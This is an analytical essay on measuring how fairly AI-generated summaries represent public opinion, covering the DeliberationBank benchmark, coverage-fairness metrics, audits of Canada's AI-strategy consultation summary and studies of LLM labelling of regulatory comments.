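Shenzhe Zhu and colleagues released one such benchmark, DeliberationBank, in October 2025 with the paper *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* They asked 3,000 people in the United States to each write an opinion on one of ten questions, with 300 people per question. Five questions had two sides, such as whether the Trump administration's tariffs would help or harm the country. The other five were open-ended, such as how AI had changed people's lives. Five language models then wrote 750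 summaries of sets of these opinions that varied in size.

A new group of 4,500 people rated the summaries, with six people rating each one. Each rater first wrote their own opinion on the question, then scored the summary from 1 to 5 on how well it represented their perspective, how informative it was, how neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it. They also compared it with a second summary.

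Asking people to rate every summary a new model writes would be slow and expensive, so the researchers trained a model to predict the ratings. This judge is a version of DeBERTa, a small language model suited to scoring text rather than writing it. Its input is the question, one person's opinion and a summary, and it gives each of the four qualities a score between 0 and 1. It would score the Mill Street summary once with Dora's opinion and once with Emil's, and the scores could differ.

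The scores take some translating, because the researchers converted ratings to the judge's scale with the formula

score = (rating + 1) / 8

The range is wide enough to include the comparisons between summaries, which they had placed on a scale from −1 to 7. A rating of 3 becomes 0.5 and a rating of 4 becomes 0.625, so each step up the five-point scale adds 0.125.

The judge scored summaries by 18 models. GPT-5 mini had the highest average over the four qualities, at 0.622, and a very small Qwen model had the lowest, at 0.550. These averages correspond to ratings of about 4.0 and 3.4. Scores rose as the input grew from 10 opinions to about 100 and then levelled off. This is odd for a measure of coverage, since each additional opinion is one more thing to cover. The rise may come from informativeness, which is part of the average, but the judge may also give higher scores to summaries that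 merely sound comprehensive.

### How far to trust the judge

On ratings held back from training, the judge's scores correlated with people's ratings at about 0.48, averaged over the four qualities. The next best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached about 0.20. The margin is smaller for representation, the quality closest to coverage, where the trained judge reached 0.47 and GPT-5 reached 0.37 after seeing five worked examples.

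A correlation of 0.47 is modest. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, the judge correctly picks which of two raters felt better represented about two times in three, compared with half the time by chance. That is too unreliable to justify telling Emil that the summary represented him badly.

Some of the error may be in the ratings. Each one came from a single person, so it is unclear how closely two people with the same opinion would have agreed. If chance accounted for half of the variation in ratings, even a perfect judge's scores could not have a correlation with them above √0.5, or about 0.71.

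The judge does much worse on topics it wasn't trained on. The researchers collected new opinions and ratings on phones in schools and on flexible work. On these topics, the correlation for representation fell to 0.20, and for informativeness it fell from 0.44 to 0.05. GPT-4.1, a larger model trained on the same ratings, also fell from 0.29 to 0.16 for representation. Mill Street would also be a new topic, so the council would need ratings from its own residents before relying on a judge like this.

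The researchers also checked whether the judge ranks models in the same order as people do. The rank correlation was 0.60 for representation and at least 0.9 for the other three qualities. If this ranking covers the five models whose summaries people rated, a random order would score 0.60 or higher about one time in six. The benchmark is therefore weak evidence about which model represents people best.

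### Lower scores for two kinds of minority

To study minorities more closely, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on tariffs and 1,000 on how AI had changed people's lives. They asked participants whether their opinion differed from most Americans', and treated those who answered yes as the minority. All the models represented this group worse than the other participants. The researchers also flagged opinions with rare content and compared their scores with those of random groups of the same size.

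| Group | Shortfall on the judge's scale | Shortfall in rating steps |
|---|---|---|
| Called their view uncommon (tariffs) | Up to 0.08 | Up to 0.64 |
| Called their view uncommon (AI and daily life) | About 0.02 | About 0.16 |
| Semantically rare opinions | 0.03 to 0.04 | 0.24 to 0.32 |
| Random groups | 0.001 to 0.002 | About 0.01 |

The two minorities barely overlapped, with a similarity of about 0.09, where 1 would mean identical groups. If this is the usual measure, which divides the number of people in both groups by the number in at least one, two groups of 100 would share only about 17 members. A council that protected everyone who felt outnumbered would therefore miss most of the people in Dora's position.

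Calling one's view uncommon is only a rough sign of belonging to a stance minority, because people can misjudge how common their opinions are. The question was also about the whole country, while the summary covered only 1,000 participants, and the balance of opinion among them may have differed.

### Whether gaps this small matter

The shortfall for rare opinions is at least 15 times as large as the shortfall for random groups, so chance doesn't explain it. The judge makes many errors on individuals, but random errors mostly cancel in an average over a large group.

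Systematic errors would not cancel out, and the comparison with random groups can't reveal them because those groups consist mostly of ordinary opinions. The judge's training data included few examples of any particular rare opinion, so it may give low scores to unusual wording even when the summary includes the point. It may also score too high, because when a model has little to go on, it tends to predict something close to the average. That would hide how badly represented some people felt. Both topics were among the ten the judge was trained on, which is reassuring.

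The researchers could answer part of this question from the existing data, without the judge. Each of the 4,500 raters wrote an opinion, so the researchers could identify the raters with rare opinions and compare the scores they gave with everyone else's. If one rater in ten had a rare opinion and ratings had a standard deviation of one point, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.05 points, small enough to detect a shortfall of 0.24 points easily.

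If the tariff gap is real, it is large enough to matter. A shortfall of 0.64 steps is equivalent to 64% of the minority rating the summary one step lower than they otherwise would, and it is about as large as the gap between the best and worst of the 18 models' overall scores. The gap of 0.02 on the open question is about a sixth of a step, which is much less worrying.

A gap can arise without unfair treatment. If 90% of participants oppose a tariff and the summary spends most of its space on their reasons, the tariff's supporters may feel less well represented even if the summary is accurate. Deciding whether a gap is unfair requires a view of how much coverage each group should get.

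### What happened to the claim about input order

An early abstract of *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, still posted on a Stanford web page, says that language models risk "exhibiting bias with respect to the input order". The abstract gives this risk as a reason for doing the study, and the only weakness it lists among its findings is the neglect of minority positions. The revised paper found no meaningful order effect, which therefore doesn't reverse an earlier finding.

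The paper's list of contributions was worded less carefully and included order bias among the biases identified. But the main analysis examined input size, topic, question type and model size, and did not test order. The researchers later dropped the warning from the abstract and reported an order test in an appendix. They most likely suspected an order effect, tested for it and didn't confirm it. Nothing indicates that they had measured an effect that later disappeared.

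### Equal and proportional coverage

Computer scientists were studying fair summaries when most systems still built them by selecting whole posts or sentences, so fairness could be measured by counting how many came from each group. *Fairness for Whom?* (2021) describes two standards. Equal representation takes the same number of items from each group, and proportional representation keeps each group's share the same as in the input. *Summarizing User-generated Textual Content* (2018) also describes a looser version of proportional representation called "no adverse impact", which comes from American rules on hiring. It doesn't recommend any of the three over the others.

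Suppose 100 supporters and 50 opponents of the Mill Street closure each post one message, and the summary quotes ten of the supporters. Equal representation requires quoting ten opponents, and proportional representation requires five. Under the rule of thumb used in hiring, a group's selection rate should be at least four fifths of the highest rate among the groups, so the summary should quote at least four opponents.

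Coverage is harder to count when a model writes in its own words. In *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) defined a fair summary as one that doesn't underrepresent any group's perspectives, and proposed four automatic measures of how much the summary's perspectives differ from the source's.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization* that proportional representation fails when people repeat one another. In the version of Mill Street with 100 residents, 69 of the 70 supporters give the same reason, the walk to school. A proportional summary of ten sentences would need seven sentences for the supporters, and most of these would repeat that reason. A model can avoid this by stating the reason once and attributing it to "most residents".

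Their alternative, Equal Coverage, first has a model split the summary into simple claims. A second model estimates the probability that each contribution implies each claim. A group's coverage, p_k, is the average of these probabilities over its members and all the claims, and p is the same average for everyone. With K groups, the unfairness of the summary is

EC = (1/K) Σ |p − p_k|

Suppose the Mill Street summary makes two claims, that the closure would make the walk to school safer and that it would hurt trade. Assume the second model makes no mistakes. The supporters' coverage is (69/70 + 0)/2 = 0.493, because 69 of their 70 opinions imply the first claim and none imply the second. The opponents' coverage is (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5, and the overall average is 0.495.

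| Claims in the summary | Supporters | Opponents | EC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to school | 0.986 | 0 | 0.493 |
| Walk to school, trade | 0.493 | 0.5 | 0.004 |
| Walk to school, trade, ambulances | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 |

Equal Coverage immediately detects when a summary leaves out the 30 opponents, but its score barely depends on whether the summary includes Dora. Like every measure that averages over groups, it can detect neglect only of groups that somebody has defined in advance.

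A low value can also mean that the summary covers nobody. A text about the weather would get a perfect 0, since no resident's comment implies any of it. This may explain why, in tests by Li and colleagues, sentences picked at random had a better Equal Coverage score than all 13 language models on four of five collections of texts, and tied with the best model on the fifth. A random sentence usually reflects one person's post, so coverage is low for all groups and the gaps between them are small. A council should look at average coverage alongside this score.

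In a test of whether people share this idea of fairness, three raters each judged 25 summaries of product reviews for which the two standards gave different results. Their judgments were closer to Equal Coverage in 17 cases and to proportional representation in eight. The sample is small, and the stakes are much lower for product reviews than for a public consultation.

### Which groups the models favour

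A system can have acceptable scores on individual summaries and still favour the same side every time. Li and colleagues measure this with Coverage Parity, which averages each group's gains and losses over many summaries and then takes the absolute value. A gain of 0.1 for supporters in every summary therefore averages to 0.1, whereas gains of 0.1 in half of the summaries and losses of 0.1 in the other half cancel out.

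The models' biases depended on the material. Most of the 13 models over-represented negative opinions in product reviews. All of them over-represented left-leaning tweets, but most over-represented right-leaning news articles. In tweets, they over-represented support for a proposal or claim, while in news they over-represented opposition. A model's record on one kind of material is therefore poor evidence of which side it would over-represent on another. No model was the fairest on both measures, but Claude 3 Sonnet had the best combined result.

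On product reviews, the models also tended to favour the majority, though not equally for both sides. When most reviews were negative, Gemma 2 27B gave the positive ones coverage 0.076 below average. When most were positive, the negative ones were only 0.005 below. Llama 2 70B treated negative minorities worse, with a shortfall of 0.049 compared with 0.034 for positive ones. GPT-3.5 gave negative minorities more than average coverage. An auditor who tested only positive or only negative minorities could easily reach the wrong conclusion.

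### Newer models and attempts to make them fairer

The evidence is mixed on whether larger and newer models are fairer. Li and colleagues tested six model families on individual summaries, and larger models were generally fairer within five of them. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (Huang, Maab and Yamagishi, 2026) tested 13 open models on news stories that left-wing, centrist and right-wing outlets had all covered. Mid-sized models did better overall than the largest ones across five fairness measures. The two studies used different measures, so neither result refutes the other.

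Huang and colleagues also found that summaries under-represented centrist views and over-represented partisan ones. Their method could explain part of this, because they labelled articles by the publisher's general leaning, and some of their measures used a classifier developed for news articles to label single sentences. They tried several prompts that asked for fairness, but the effect depended heavily on the model. None of their interventions fixed the imbalance on the last measure, which compares how positively the sources and the summary portray the people and organisations they mention.

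*REFER* suggests that prompts that make a model count opinions help large models more than small ones. In *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* (Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi, 2025), a prompt describing the mix of opinions made summaries fairer but lowered their quality. A model that compared Gemma 2's summaries with and without this prompt preferred those without it by 43 to 51 percentage points on fluency, relevance and factual accuracy.

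Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi had more success with training. They had a model write three summaries of each set of documents. The first covered all the documents, the second left out a few from the group that the first summary had covered most, and the third left out a few from the group it had covered least. They then trained the model to prefer the fairest of the three to the least fair. In three small open models, this reduced unfairness by 12% to 21% on Equal Coverage and by 62% to 73% on Coverage Parity, without harming quality. People judged the summaries fairer than those from a standard training method in 18 of 30 pairs, and less fair in nine.

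This training method produces the pairs of summaries that a leave-group-out test needs, although the researchers used them only to compare coverage. In all three models, training on these summaries led to better Equal Coverage than training on three runs with identical input. This may be evidence of influence, because it suggests that removing a few documents changed coverage by more than the noise floor.

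Another approach computes the group's opinion separately and uses the language model only to write it up. Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, studied film reviews, where critics openly disagreed about some aspect of roughly 40% of the films. When models had to combine conflicting reviews while writing, GPT-5 and one mid-sized Qwen model did reasonably well, but others did much worse. The researchers' system first records each critic's verdict on seven aspects, such as plot and pacing. It then computes the combined verdict that disagrees least with the critics, and a language model puts this into words. The results were consistently good across models.

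Whether this protects a minority depends on how the system combines disagreements. With four residents for the closure and Emil against it, the verdict "for" conflicts with one person's view and "against" conflicts with four. Minimising total disagreement therefore selects "for" and leaves out Emil's view. If the system instead minimises the largest disagreement with any one person, the two verdicts tie, and Aghaebe and colleagues average tied verdicts into a mixed one. Separately, Dora's point would be lost if the fixed list of aspects had no entry for emergency access.

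### Why a coverage score cannot show influence

Two aggregators could produce identical Mill Street summaries, one by reading every comment and the other by guessing from the council's question alone. Even with a perfect judge, each resident's coverage score would be the same for both summaries, although no resident influenced the second.

In DeliberationBank, the models that wrote the summaries did not receive the opinions of the 4,500 raters, so no rater influenced the summary they judged. When a rater gave a summary 5 out of 5 for representing their perspective, the matching view came from another participant or from the model. These ratings trained the judge model to recognise a good match, but they don't show whose contribution produced it.

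The opposite can also happen. Suppose the council states in its question that only 200 cars a day use Mill Street. Gita replies only that the council counted them on a public holiday. Hana, like 60 others, writes that the closure would make the walk to school safer. Without Gita's comment, the summary would make three claims, about the walk to school, trade and the 200 cars. Because of her comment, the model leaves out the claim about the cars, but it doesn't mention the error.

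| Participant | Share of the summary's claims implied by their comment | Churn in claims if the auditor removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Hana | 1/2 | 0 |
| Gita | 0 | 1 − 4/5 = 0.2 |

A coverage audit would list Gita as neglected and Hana as well represented, even though only Gita changed the text. Readers can't find Gita's point in the summary, but that doesn't mean the aggregator ignored her.

DeliberationBank could support a simple test of influence with little extra computation. The models summarised sets of 10 to 300 opinions on each question, so most sets left some people out. The published analysis scores each summary only from the viewpoint of people whose opinions were included, but the judge could also score it for those left out. If the researchers chose the sets at random, the difference between the two groups' average scores would estimate how much being included improves a person's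 coverage, much as the 2022 omission experiment did with real participants' agreement. For one model and one question, this would take about 9,000 scores, or under five minutes at 0.03 seconds each.

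## Audits of AI summaries in real public consultations

In October 2025 the Canadian government gave the public 30 days to answer 26 questions about its next AI strategy, then used language models to process the answers. It published both the answers and the summary, so outsiders could compare them.

### How Canada summarised 64,600 answers

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED) received more than 64,600 answers in its consultation on Canada's next AI strategy. Mahajan, who audited the result, puts the number of participants at 11,383. ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026) describes a "classification pipeline" built from four language models, one each from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models cleaned the answers and sorted them into themes and subthemes. Staff reviewed the work at several stages and checked that the pipeline sorted at least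 90% of the answers correctly.

At a success rate of exactly 90%, about 6,460 answers would be in the wrong theme. These errors would do little harm if they were random, but a lot if they mainly affected people who, like Dora, made a point that fitted no common theme. BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada’s AI consultation* points out that ISED did not explain how it measured success.

The published report covers each of eight topics in a few short paragraphs and doesn't include how many people held any view, so BetaKit counted keywords in the answers. Words about economic benefits appeared in 35.6% of entries and words about harms in 34.6%. A keyword count can't distinguish "privacy is my main worry" from "people worry too much about privacy", but it suggests that harms were a major topic. The minister's office did not comment on how the government had weighted the responses.

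ISED used the same approach to summarise 32 reports from a task force of experts. Geist (2026), in *An Illusion of Consensus*, had ChatGPT and Perplexity summarise the same reports and compared the results with the official version. The experts disagreed about regulation, and some warned that broad rules would slow the use of AI and put Canadian companies at a disadvantage. The official summary presents trust as a goal that everyone shares. Geist's comparison is not quite even, because he asked the models for areas of disagreement, which will produce more of them. But readers can confirm the omission in the official section on trust, which reports "widespread support" for safeguards and doesn't mention the warnings.

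### What the audit measured

Mahajan examined two of the eight topics, "education and skills" and "safe AI and public trust". ISED had summarised each in six sentences, using 104 words for education and 89 for trust. Mahajan compared these summaries with 2,496 records on education and 2,757 on trust. The 5,253 records came from 2,861 people, 2,392 of whom had answered on both topics. Mahajan left out answers in French and answers of fewer than five words, so the audit can't show how well the summaries covered people who wrote in French.

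Each person's coverage score is their highest similarity with any sentence of the summary:

c(i) = max_j cos(e_i, s_j)

Here e_i is the embedding of everything person i wrote on the topic, and s_j is the embedding of the summary's jth sentence. The average score was 0.514 for education and 0.533 for trust.

These averages mean little without something to compare them with, because similarity between embeddings has no natural scale. An average of 0.514 could be good or bad for a 104-word summary of 2,496 people's views.

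### How the choice of baseline reversed the result

In the April 2026 version, Mahajan drew six participants at random, treated their submissions as the summary, and recomputed everyone's coverage. Repeating this 2,000 times gave the following results.

| | Education | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Official summary | 0.514 | 0.533 |
| Six random submissions (average) | 0.565 | 0.579 |
| Standard deviation between draws | 0.024 | 0.022 |

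The official summaries scored 9.1% and 8.0% lower than the random submissions. Mahajan concluded that the summaries represented the public worse than a random set of quotes would have.

But a submission, which combined a person's answers to up to three questions, can be much longer than a sentence. The April paper doesn't describe any adjustment for length. If submissions averaged 100 words (an invented figure), the random "summary" on trust would have had 600 words, compared with 89 in the government's. A longer text can cover more subjects. It also helps that participants wrote it, since its style will be closer to other participants' writing than to official prose.

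In the abstract of a revised version, Mahajan compares the official summaries with random text of exactly the same length and gets the opposite result. The summaries now have higher average coverage, though the difference is significant with only some embedding models. Mahajan doesn't explain the change in the abstract. The matched length is the most likely reason, because the number of records and the topics are the same, but other parts of the method may have changed too.

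The April result was also weaker than it looked. Both official summaries were about 2.1 standard deviations below the random average. If the draws followed a normal distribution, nearly 2% of them would have done at least as badly, which is hard to reconcile with the reported p-value of less than 0.001.

A second measure in the April paper, the Wasserstein distance, gave even less support. It assigns a sixth of the participants to each sentence so that the total distance is as small as possible, which means a summary scores badly if several of its sentences are close to very few participants. The official summaries were further from the participants than the average random draw, but only by 1.6 standard deviations for education and 0.8 for trust. For trust, about one random draw in five would have been further from the participants than the government's text.

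Beating random text is a low standard. The revised abstract reports a more demanding comparison. An algorithm selected passages from some submissions, within the same word limit, and Mahajan tested how well they covered other submissions. The selected passages scored higher than the official summaries, both on average and for the people with the lowest scores. This is the most useful finding about the summaries as a whole, because it shows that higher scores were possible without a longer text. It doesn't show that participants would have preferred the selected passages, which had the advantage of being in participants' own style.

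Neither version appears to include a summary written entirely by people. In April, Mahajan attributed the gaps to how language models summarise, but civil servants asked to fit 2,757 submissions into 89 words might have left out the same views. ISED's staff also edited the models' output, so they may have introduced some of the omissions.

### A threshold that always marks about one person in six

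The April paper reports that the summaries "effectively excluded" 16.9% of participants on education and 15.3% on trust. Mahajan counted a person as excluded if their score was more than one standard deviation below the average, a threshold of 0.39 for education and 0.42 for trust.

In any normal distribution, 15.9% of values are more than one standard deviation below the average. If ISED had written a much better summary that raised everyone's score by 0.2, the average and the threshold would also have risen by 0.2, and the same 421 people would have counted as excluded from the education summary. A much worse summary could give the same figure. The percentages are therefore almost useless for judging a summary's quality, as a comparison with a normal distribution at several thresholds shows.

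| Threshold | Normal distribution | Education | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 standard deviations below average | 30.9% | 31.8% | 26.4% |
| 1 standard deviation below | 15.9% | 16.9% | 15.3% |
| 2 standard deviations below | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.6% |

The one interesting departure is in the bottom right corner, where about 127 people had extremely low trust scores, twice as many as a normal distribution would give.

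An auditor could avoid the problem by fixing the threshold in advance. For example, readers could compare 200 submissions with the summary and judge whether it reflects each one. The auditor would then look for the score below which readers usually say a submission is not reflected. If there were no such score, the auditor would have a reason to stop using embeddings for this purpose.

### Which participants had the lowest scores

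A relative threshold can still show which participants are represented worse than others. Mahajan used an algorithm to group similar submissions into nine clusters for education and seven for trust. GPT-4o mini named most of the clusters based on ten typical submissions from each. If the summaries had covered all the clusters equally well, about 16% of the submissions in each would have fallen below the threshold, but the actual shares were very uneven.

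| Topic | Cluster | Records | Below threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | Workforce skills for the digital economy | 335 | 0% |
| Education | Holistic education and community engagement | 304 | 34.5% |
| Education | Opposition to AI in society | 387 | 40.3% |
| Education | Critique of educational technology | 173 | 78.6% |
| Trust | Distrust in technology and oversight | 193 | 88.1% |

The last three education clusters in the table contain 35% of the records on that topic but about 94% of the records below the threshold, a difference too large to be explained by chance. The same clusters scored poorly with all three embedding models Mahajan tried. The revised abstract still reports that low coverage was concentrated among critics of educational technology and people who distrusted technology and oversight.

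It is less clear that the summaries ignored these people. The last sentence of the trust summary reports "strong skepticism toward generative AI" and demands for strict regulation. Someone who wrote that they would never trust AI, or the officials supposed to control it, might get a low score because an angry personal statement differs in style from a list of policy demands. Mahajan acknowledges this limitation, giving the example of someone who writes that AI will destroy the teaching profession. A summary that mentions "concerns about job displacement" makes the same point more generally, but the two texts are only moderately similar.

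But the summary's sentence about demands for strict regulation may also have misreported the distrustful participants, because a person who doesn't believe that oversight can work is not asking for more of it. To decide which explanation is right, someone would need to read a sample of the roughly 170 low-scoring submissions in that cluster, which are available in the public dataset.

### Short answers and firm wording

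Mahajan also looked for features of the writing that predicted coverage. Answers in the shortest fifth scored 0.039 lower on education and 0.037 lower on trust, about a third of a standard deviation. Answers with more assertive wording than usual scored 0.023 and 0.025 higher. Hedged answers, with phrases like "I think" and "perhaps", also scored slightly higher.

These differences are not evidence that the pipeline penalised brief or timid people, because a short answer contains less for any summary sentence to match. Mahajan tried to isolate the effect of length with a method that compares short answers with otherwise similar longer ones, but the paper lists word count among the characteristics it holds constant. No answer in the shortest fifth has the same word count as an answer outside it, so the estimate depends on the statistical model's assumptions instead of real comparisons.

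The result for assertive wording has a similar weakness. The list of assertive words includes "critical". Unless the phrase "critical thinking" was excluded, anyone who recommended teaching it would have counted as assertive, and the education summary has a sentence about it. That overlap can't explain the similar result for trust, but people there may have used the vocabulary of regulation. A perturbation test would settle whether the wording itself mattered.

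Of the 2,392 people who answered on both topics, 154 scored below both thresholds, compared with about 54 expected if scores on the two topics were unrelated. Mahajan suggests that some citizens may be "structurally invisible" to AI summaries because of how they write. But consistent opinions could produce the same pattern, since a person who rejects AI in schools will probably also distrust AI elsewhere.

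### Problems that a reader can check

In the April paper, Mahajan also compared key phrases extracted from the submissions and the summaries. Between 77% and 83% of the summaries' phrases also appeared in the submissions, but only 13% to 18% of the submissions' phrases appeared in the summaries. Mahajan calls this inconsistent with "good-faith compression".

Any short summary would match only a small share of the key phrases in the submissions. Each summary had 30 key phrases and each set of submissions had almost 2,300, so even if all 30 had come from participants, they could not have matched most of them. The match reached 13% only because the comparison counted some phrases as matching when they merely shared words.

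Other findings are more credible because readers can check them against the text. The education summary reports that critical thinking and ethical reasoning "were emphasized over narrow technical training". According to Mahajan, the participants whose submissions were closest to this sentence wanted the humanities and critical thinking to replace training in AI, whereas the summary calls for AI education throughout school and university. GPT-4o mini identified this reversal. Its five runs mostly agreed, so its judgements were stable, but this doesn't show that they were correct.

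The summary's opening is an even clearer problem. It begins "The respondents had a clear view: Canada needs a dual approach", meaning digital literacy for everyone and advanced AI skills for specialists. About 35% of the records on education were in clusters that GPT-4o mini labelled as scepticism, opposition or critique. Some of these people may still have wanted digital literacy classes, but a reader of the six-sentence summary would not learn that many respondents objected to AI in education. Changing "The respondents" to "Many respondents" would have corrected the opening without adding a word. Emil had the same complaint about "Residents support" in the Mill Street summary.

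These findings concern coverage. To learn whether the distrustful participants influenced the trust summary, ISED would need a leave-group-out test, which regenerates the summary without their submissions. If the sentence about strong scepticism disappeared, that would show they had influence despite their low scores.

### How much depends on the model

Evaluations of other deployed tools, such as the British tests of Consult and CAT, have mostly examined how the tools sort responses into themes before the summary is written. They are a better guide to sorting errors than the Canadian audit because officials read the individual responses. But even when the list of themes is complete, the final text may omit some of them or misstate their support.

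At least seven US federal agencies report using AI to help analyse public comments, according to *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026). Najera and colleagues' comparison of four models shows why the accuracy figures agencies usually check are not enough. The models were over 90% accurate at identifying whether comments supported or opposed the proposed food-stocking rule. But when the models chose their own themes, all four assigned the same theme to only 18 of the 1,260 comments (1.4%), even after the researchers had grouped labels with similar meanings. For 78.3% of the comments, the models gave three or four different themes.

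A convenience store worker warned in one comment that having to display a set number of items would make fresh food spoil. Gemini labelled this "Inventory waste", GPT-5.4 chose "small store burden", and the other two models chose "small business impact". None of these labels is wrong, but a report based on Gemini's would probably mention wasted food, while one based on the others might mention only costs to small shops and leave out the worker's specific argument.

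The expert list of 17 categories raised full agreement to 29.9%, but the models' choice of theme still matched human labels only 41% to 70% of the time, depending on the model. The same runs were 91% to 93% accurate on support and opposition. Because accuracy can vary this much with the labelling task, ISED's figure of 90% is hard to interpret. It could be excellent for a long list of specific intents or unimpressive for a short list of broad ones.

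Najera and colleagues recommend keeping each model's label and sending the comments on which models disagree to human readers. They tried this with one reader and 40 comments. After seeing the models' labels, the reader changed 21 of their own, and nine of the new labels expressed an idea that neither the reader nor any model had suggested in the first round. Seeing the disagreements seems to have prompted the reader to think again instead of just copying a model. ISED also ran four models, so it may already have the information needed to find comments on which its models disagree.

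### When one sender submits thousands of responses

An aggregator could give every response equal influence and still be very unfair to people if bots submitted many of the responses. In the British vaping consultation of 2023, for example, the health department attributed about three quarters of the responses to bots. In *Most responses to smoking bill consultation ‘generated by AI bots’*, Bowthorpe (2026) reports that researchers believe this was the first large-scale automated interference in a formal public health consultation.

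According to the figures Black quotes, about 28,500 of the 118,756 responses were genuine, and about 22,700 of those supported the plans. If all the fraudulent responses opposed the plans, an aggregator that weighted every response equally would have reported 19% support. Each genuine respondent would have had less than a quarter of the influence they should have had, and whoever ran the bots would have had 76% of the total influence.

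None of the influence tests would detect this if the auditor treated each response as a separate participant, because every response would have the same weight. An auditor first has to decide who counts as one person, then measure that person's influence by removing everything they sent.

That decision usually depends on a filter, whose mistakes may favour one side. Here the bots opposed restrictions, so real opponents were more likely to resemble them, especially if they had copied text from a campaign. If 5% of the flagged responses came from real opponents, support among genuine respondents would have been 69% instead of 80%. Opponents would have been the majority only if almost 19% of the flagged responses came from real opponents. A department could publish this kind of calculation with its results to show readers how much the conclusion depends on the filter.

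Removing copies isn't enough to stop a flood of similar submissions. Mahajan compared the words in every pair of submissions in the Canadian data and found almost no near-duplicates, removing only two submissions per topic. This suggests that crude copying was rare, but the check could miss paraphrases. Grouping near-identical comments before extracting their claims, as Spangher and colleagues do, works well for finding out which arguments people made, but it discards the information about how many people made them.

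### Influence on a summary and influence on policy

A participant who changes a summary has not necessarily changed a decision. Officials may ignore the summary, or may have decided before reading it. Canada launched its AI strategy, *AI for All*, on 4 June 2026, and ISED's *Enhancing trust in artificial intelligence through increased transparency* describes it as "informed by this consultation". The first of the strategy's six pillars is about protecting Canadians. But BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* notes that much of the consultation summary echoed what the minister and prime minister had already been advocating. A match between the strategy and the summary therefore can't show that the public influenced either.

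American rulemaking is easier to study because agencies publish a proposed rule, collect comments and publish the final rule. Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, used this sequence to study the Environmental Protection Agency. They divided rules into individual obligations, such as a deadline or a duty to report emissions, and used a language model to match 70,075 comments to the obligations they discussed. The agency revised 69.0% of the obligations that at least five commenters had addressed and 51.5% of the others.

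Among obligations within the same rule, the odds of revision were 1.54 times as high for the heavily discussed ones (95% confidence interval 0.83 to 2.87), so there may have been no effect. The overall pattern looks like influence, but differences between rules can also create it, as an invented example shows.

| | Heavily discussed obligations | Other obligations |
|---|---|---|
| Controversial rule | 48 of 60 revised (80%) | 32 of 40 revised (80%) |
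| Routine rule | 5 of 10 revised (50%) | 45 of 90 revised (50%) |
| Both rules | 53 of 70 revised (76%) | 77 of 130 revised (59%) |

Comments make no difference within either rule, yet the totals differ by 17 percentage points because the controversial rule attracted more comments and more revisions.

Fan and Yao also found that most revisions were to obligations that no commenter had addressed. The agency revised obligations about equally often whether they had drawn opposition (62.3%) or support (68.3%). Fan and Yao take these similar rates as evidence that the agency doesn't simply count votes, which fits the law's emphasis on substance. The rates don't show which side the revisions favored, however, because a revision can make an obligation stricter or weaker.

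Spangher and colleagues report more encouraging results from 42.3 million comments to 44 agencies. Among comments matched to provisions that an agency had modified, the agency directly adopted the wording of 10.8% in the new text and responded to the substance of another 11.8% in its own words. For provisions that the agency had added, the figures were 26% and 32%.

The two studies are compatible because Spangher and colleagues start from comments that match a changed provision, while Fan and Yao start from all the obligations in a proposal, including the many that nobody mentioned. Adopted wording is stronger evidence of influence than a higher rate of revision, since a distinctive phrase is unlikely to appear twice by chance. But the agency may have heard the same phrase in a meeting with an industry group that also sent a comment. Nobody can rerun a rulemaking without one of the comments,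 so influence on policy will remain harder to establish than influence on a summary.

An acknowledgement is also weak evidence of influence. In Love's study of 854 federal rules, cited by Fan and Yao, about two thirds of the agencies' citations of comments came with no corresponding change to the rule. An agency may have good reasons for declining a suggestion, and in data from Spangher and colleagues, agencies openly disagreed with 35% of the comments they answered. Even so, participants who find their point in an official document learn only that a person or a model registered it.

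Spangher and colleagues also had language models write their own comments on proposed rules. Only 18% to 30% of the models' feedback matched points that real commenters had made. For most of the models, the feedback agreed most with government commenters and least with labour unions. An aggregator that fills gaps in the public's comments from its own knowledge may therefore add views closer to an official's than to a union member's.

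### What participants can inspect and contest

A participant in the Canadian consultation can download the public dataset, search for their own answers and compare them with the report. The dataset has no names, so they need to remember what they wrote. But they can't trace a sentence in the report back to the submissions behind it. In an opinion article for BetaKit, the political scientist Blair Attard-Frost writes that ISED hasn't disclosed its prompts, its criteria for classifying answers or its procedures for human review. Outsiders therefore can't rerun ISED's pipeline with a given answer removed. They could run a similar pipeline on the public data, but this would only show how such systems tend to behave.

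Participants also couldn't opt out of having language models process their responses, according to Attard-Frost. Many critics of the consultation don't object to AI itself. The law professor Teresa Scassa told meadowlakeNOW that finding themes and detecting letter-writing campaigns were valid uses.

Mahajan has released a free tool, the Co-creation Provenance Lab, that lets officials upload submissions and a draft summary, see which clusters have low coverage, revise the text and measure it again. The tool also creates pages where participants can check whether the summary represents them. These pages need careful wording because, with the April threshold, about one person in six would read that the summary had left them out, no matter how good it was. Officials who revise a summary only to raise its scores could also end up copying participants' phrases without reporting their views any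 more accurately.

Zaghouani proposes a system that would trace clauses to contributions and store the links it finds. A participant could look up the clauses that their contribution supports, or the sources of any clause. The system would keep a record for each round of drafting, so Dora could see when her point about ambulances disappeared from the draft.

Each contribution in the list would get a weight combining its similarity to the clause, the effect of removing it, the number of explicit citations and human facilitators' notes. Combining these would hide the difference between coverage and influence. If similarity and the effect of removal counted equally, a comment that scored 0.9 for similarity and 0 for the effect of removal would get the same weight as one with those scores reversed. Participants would learn more from seeing the numbers separately.

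Traceability can also conflict with privacy. Attard-Frost points out that the Canadian dataset still contains job descriptions and personal anecdotes that could identify people. Links from a published sentence to its sources would make these details easier to find. Zaghouani suggests letting participants choose how visible their contributions are. A participant could then have a private link to their own record even if the public saw only totals.

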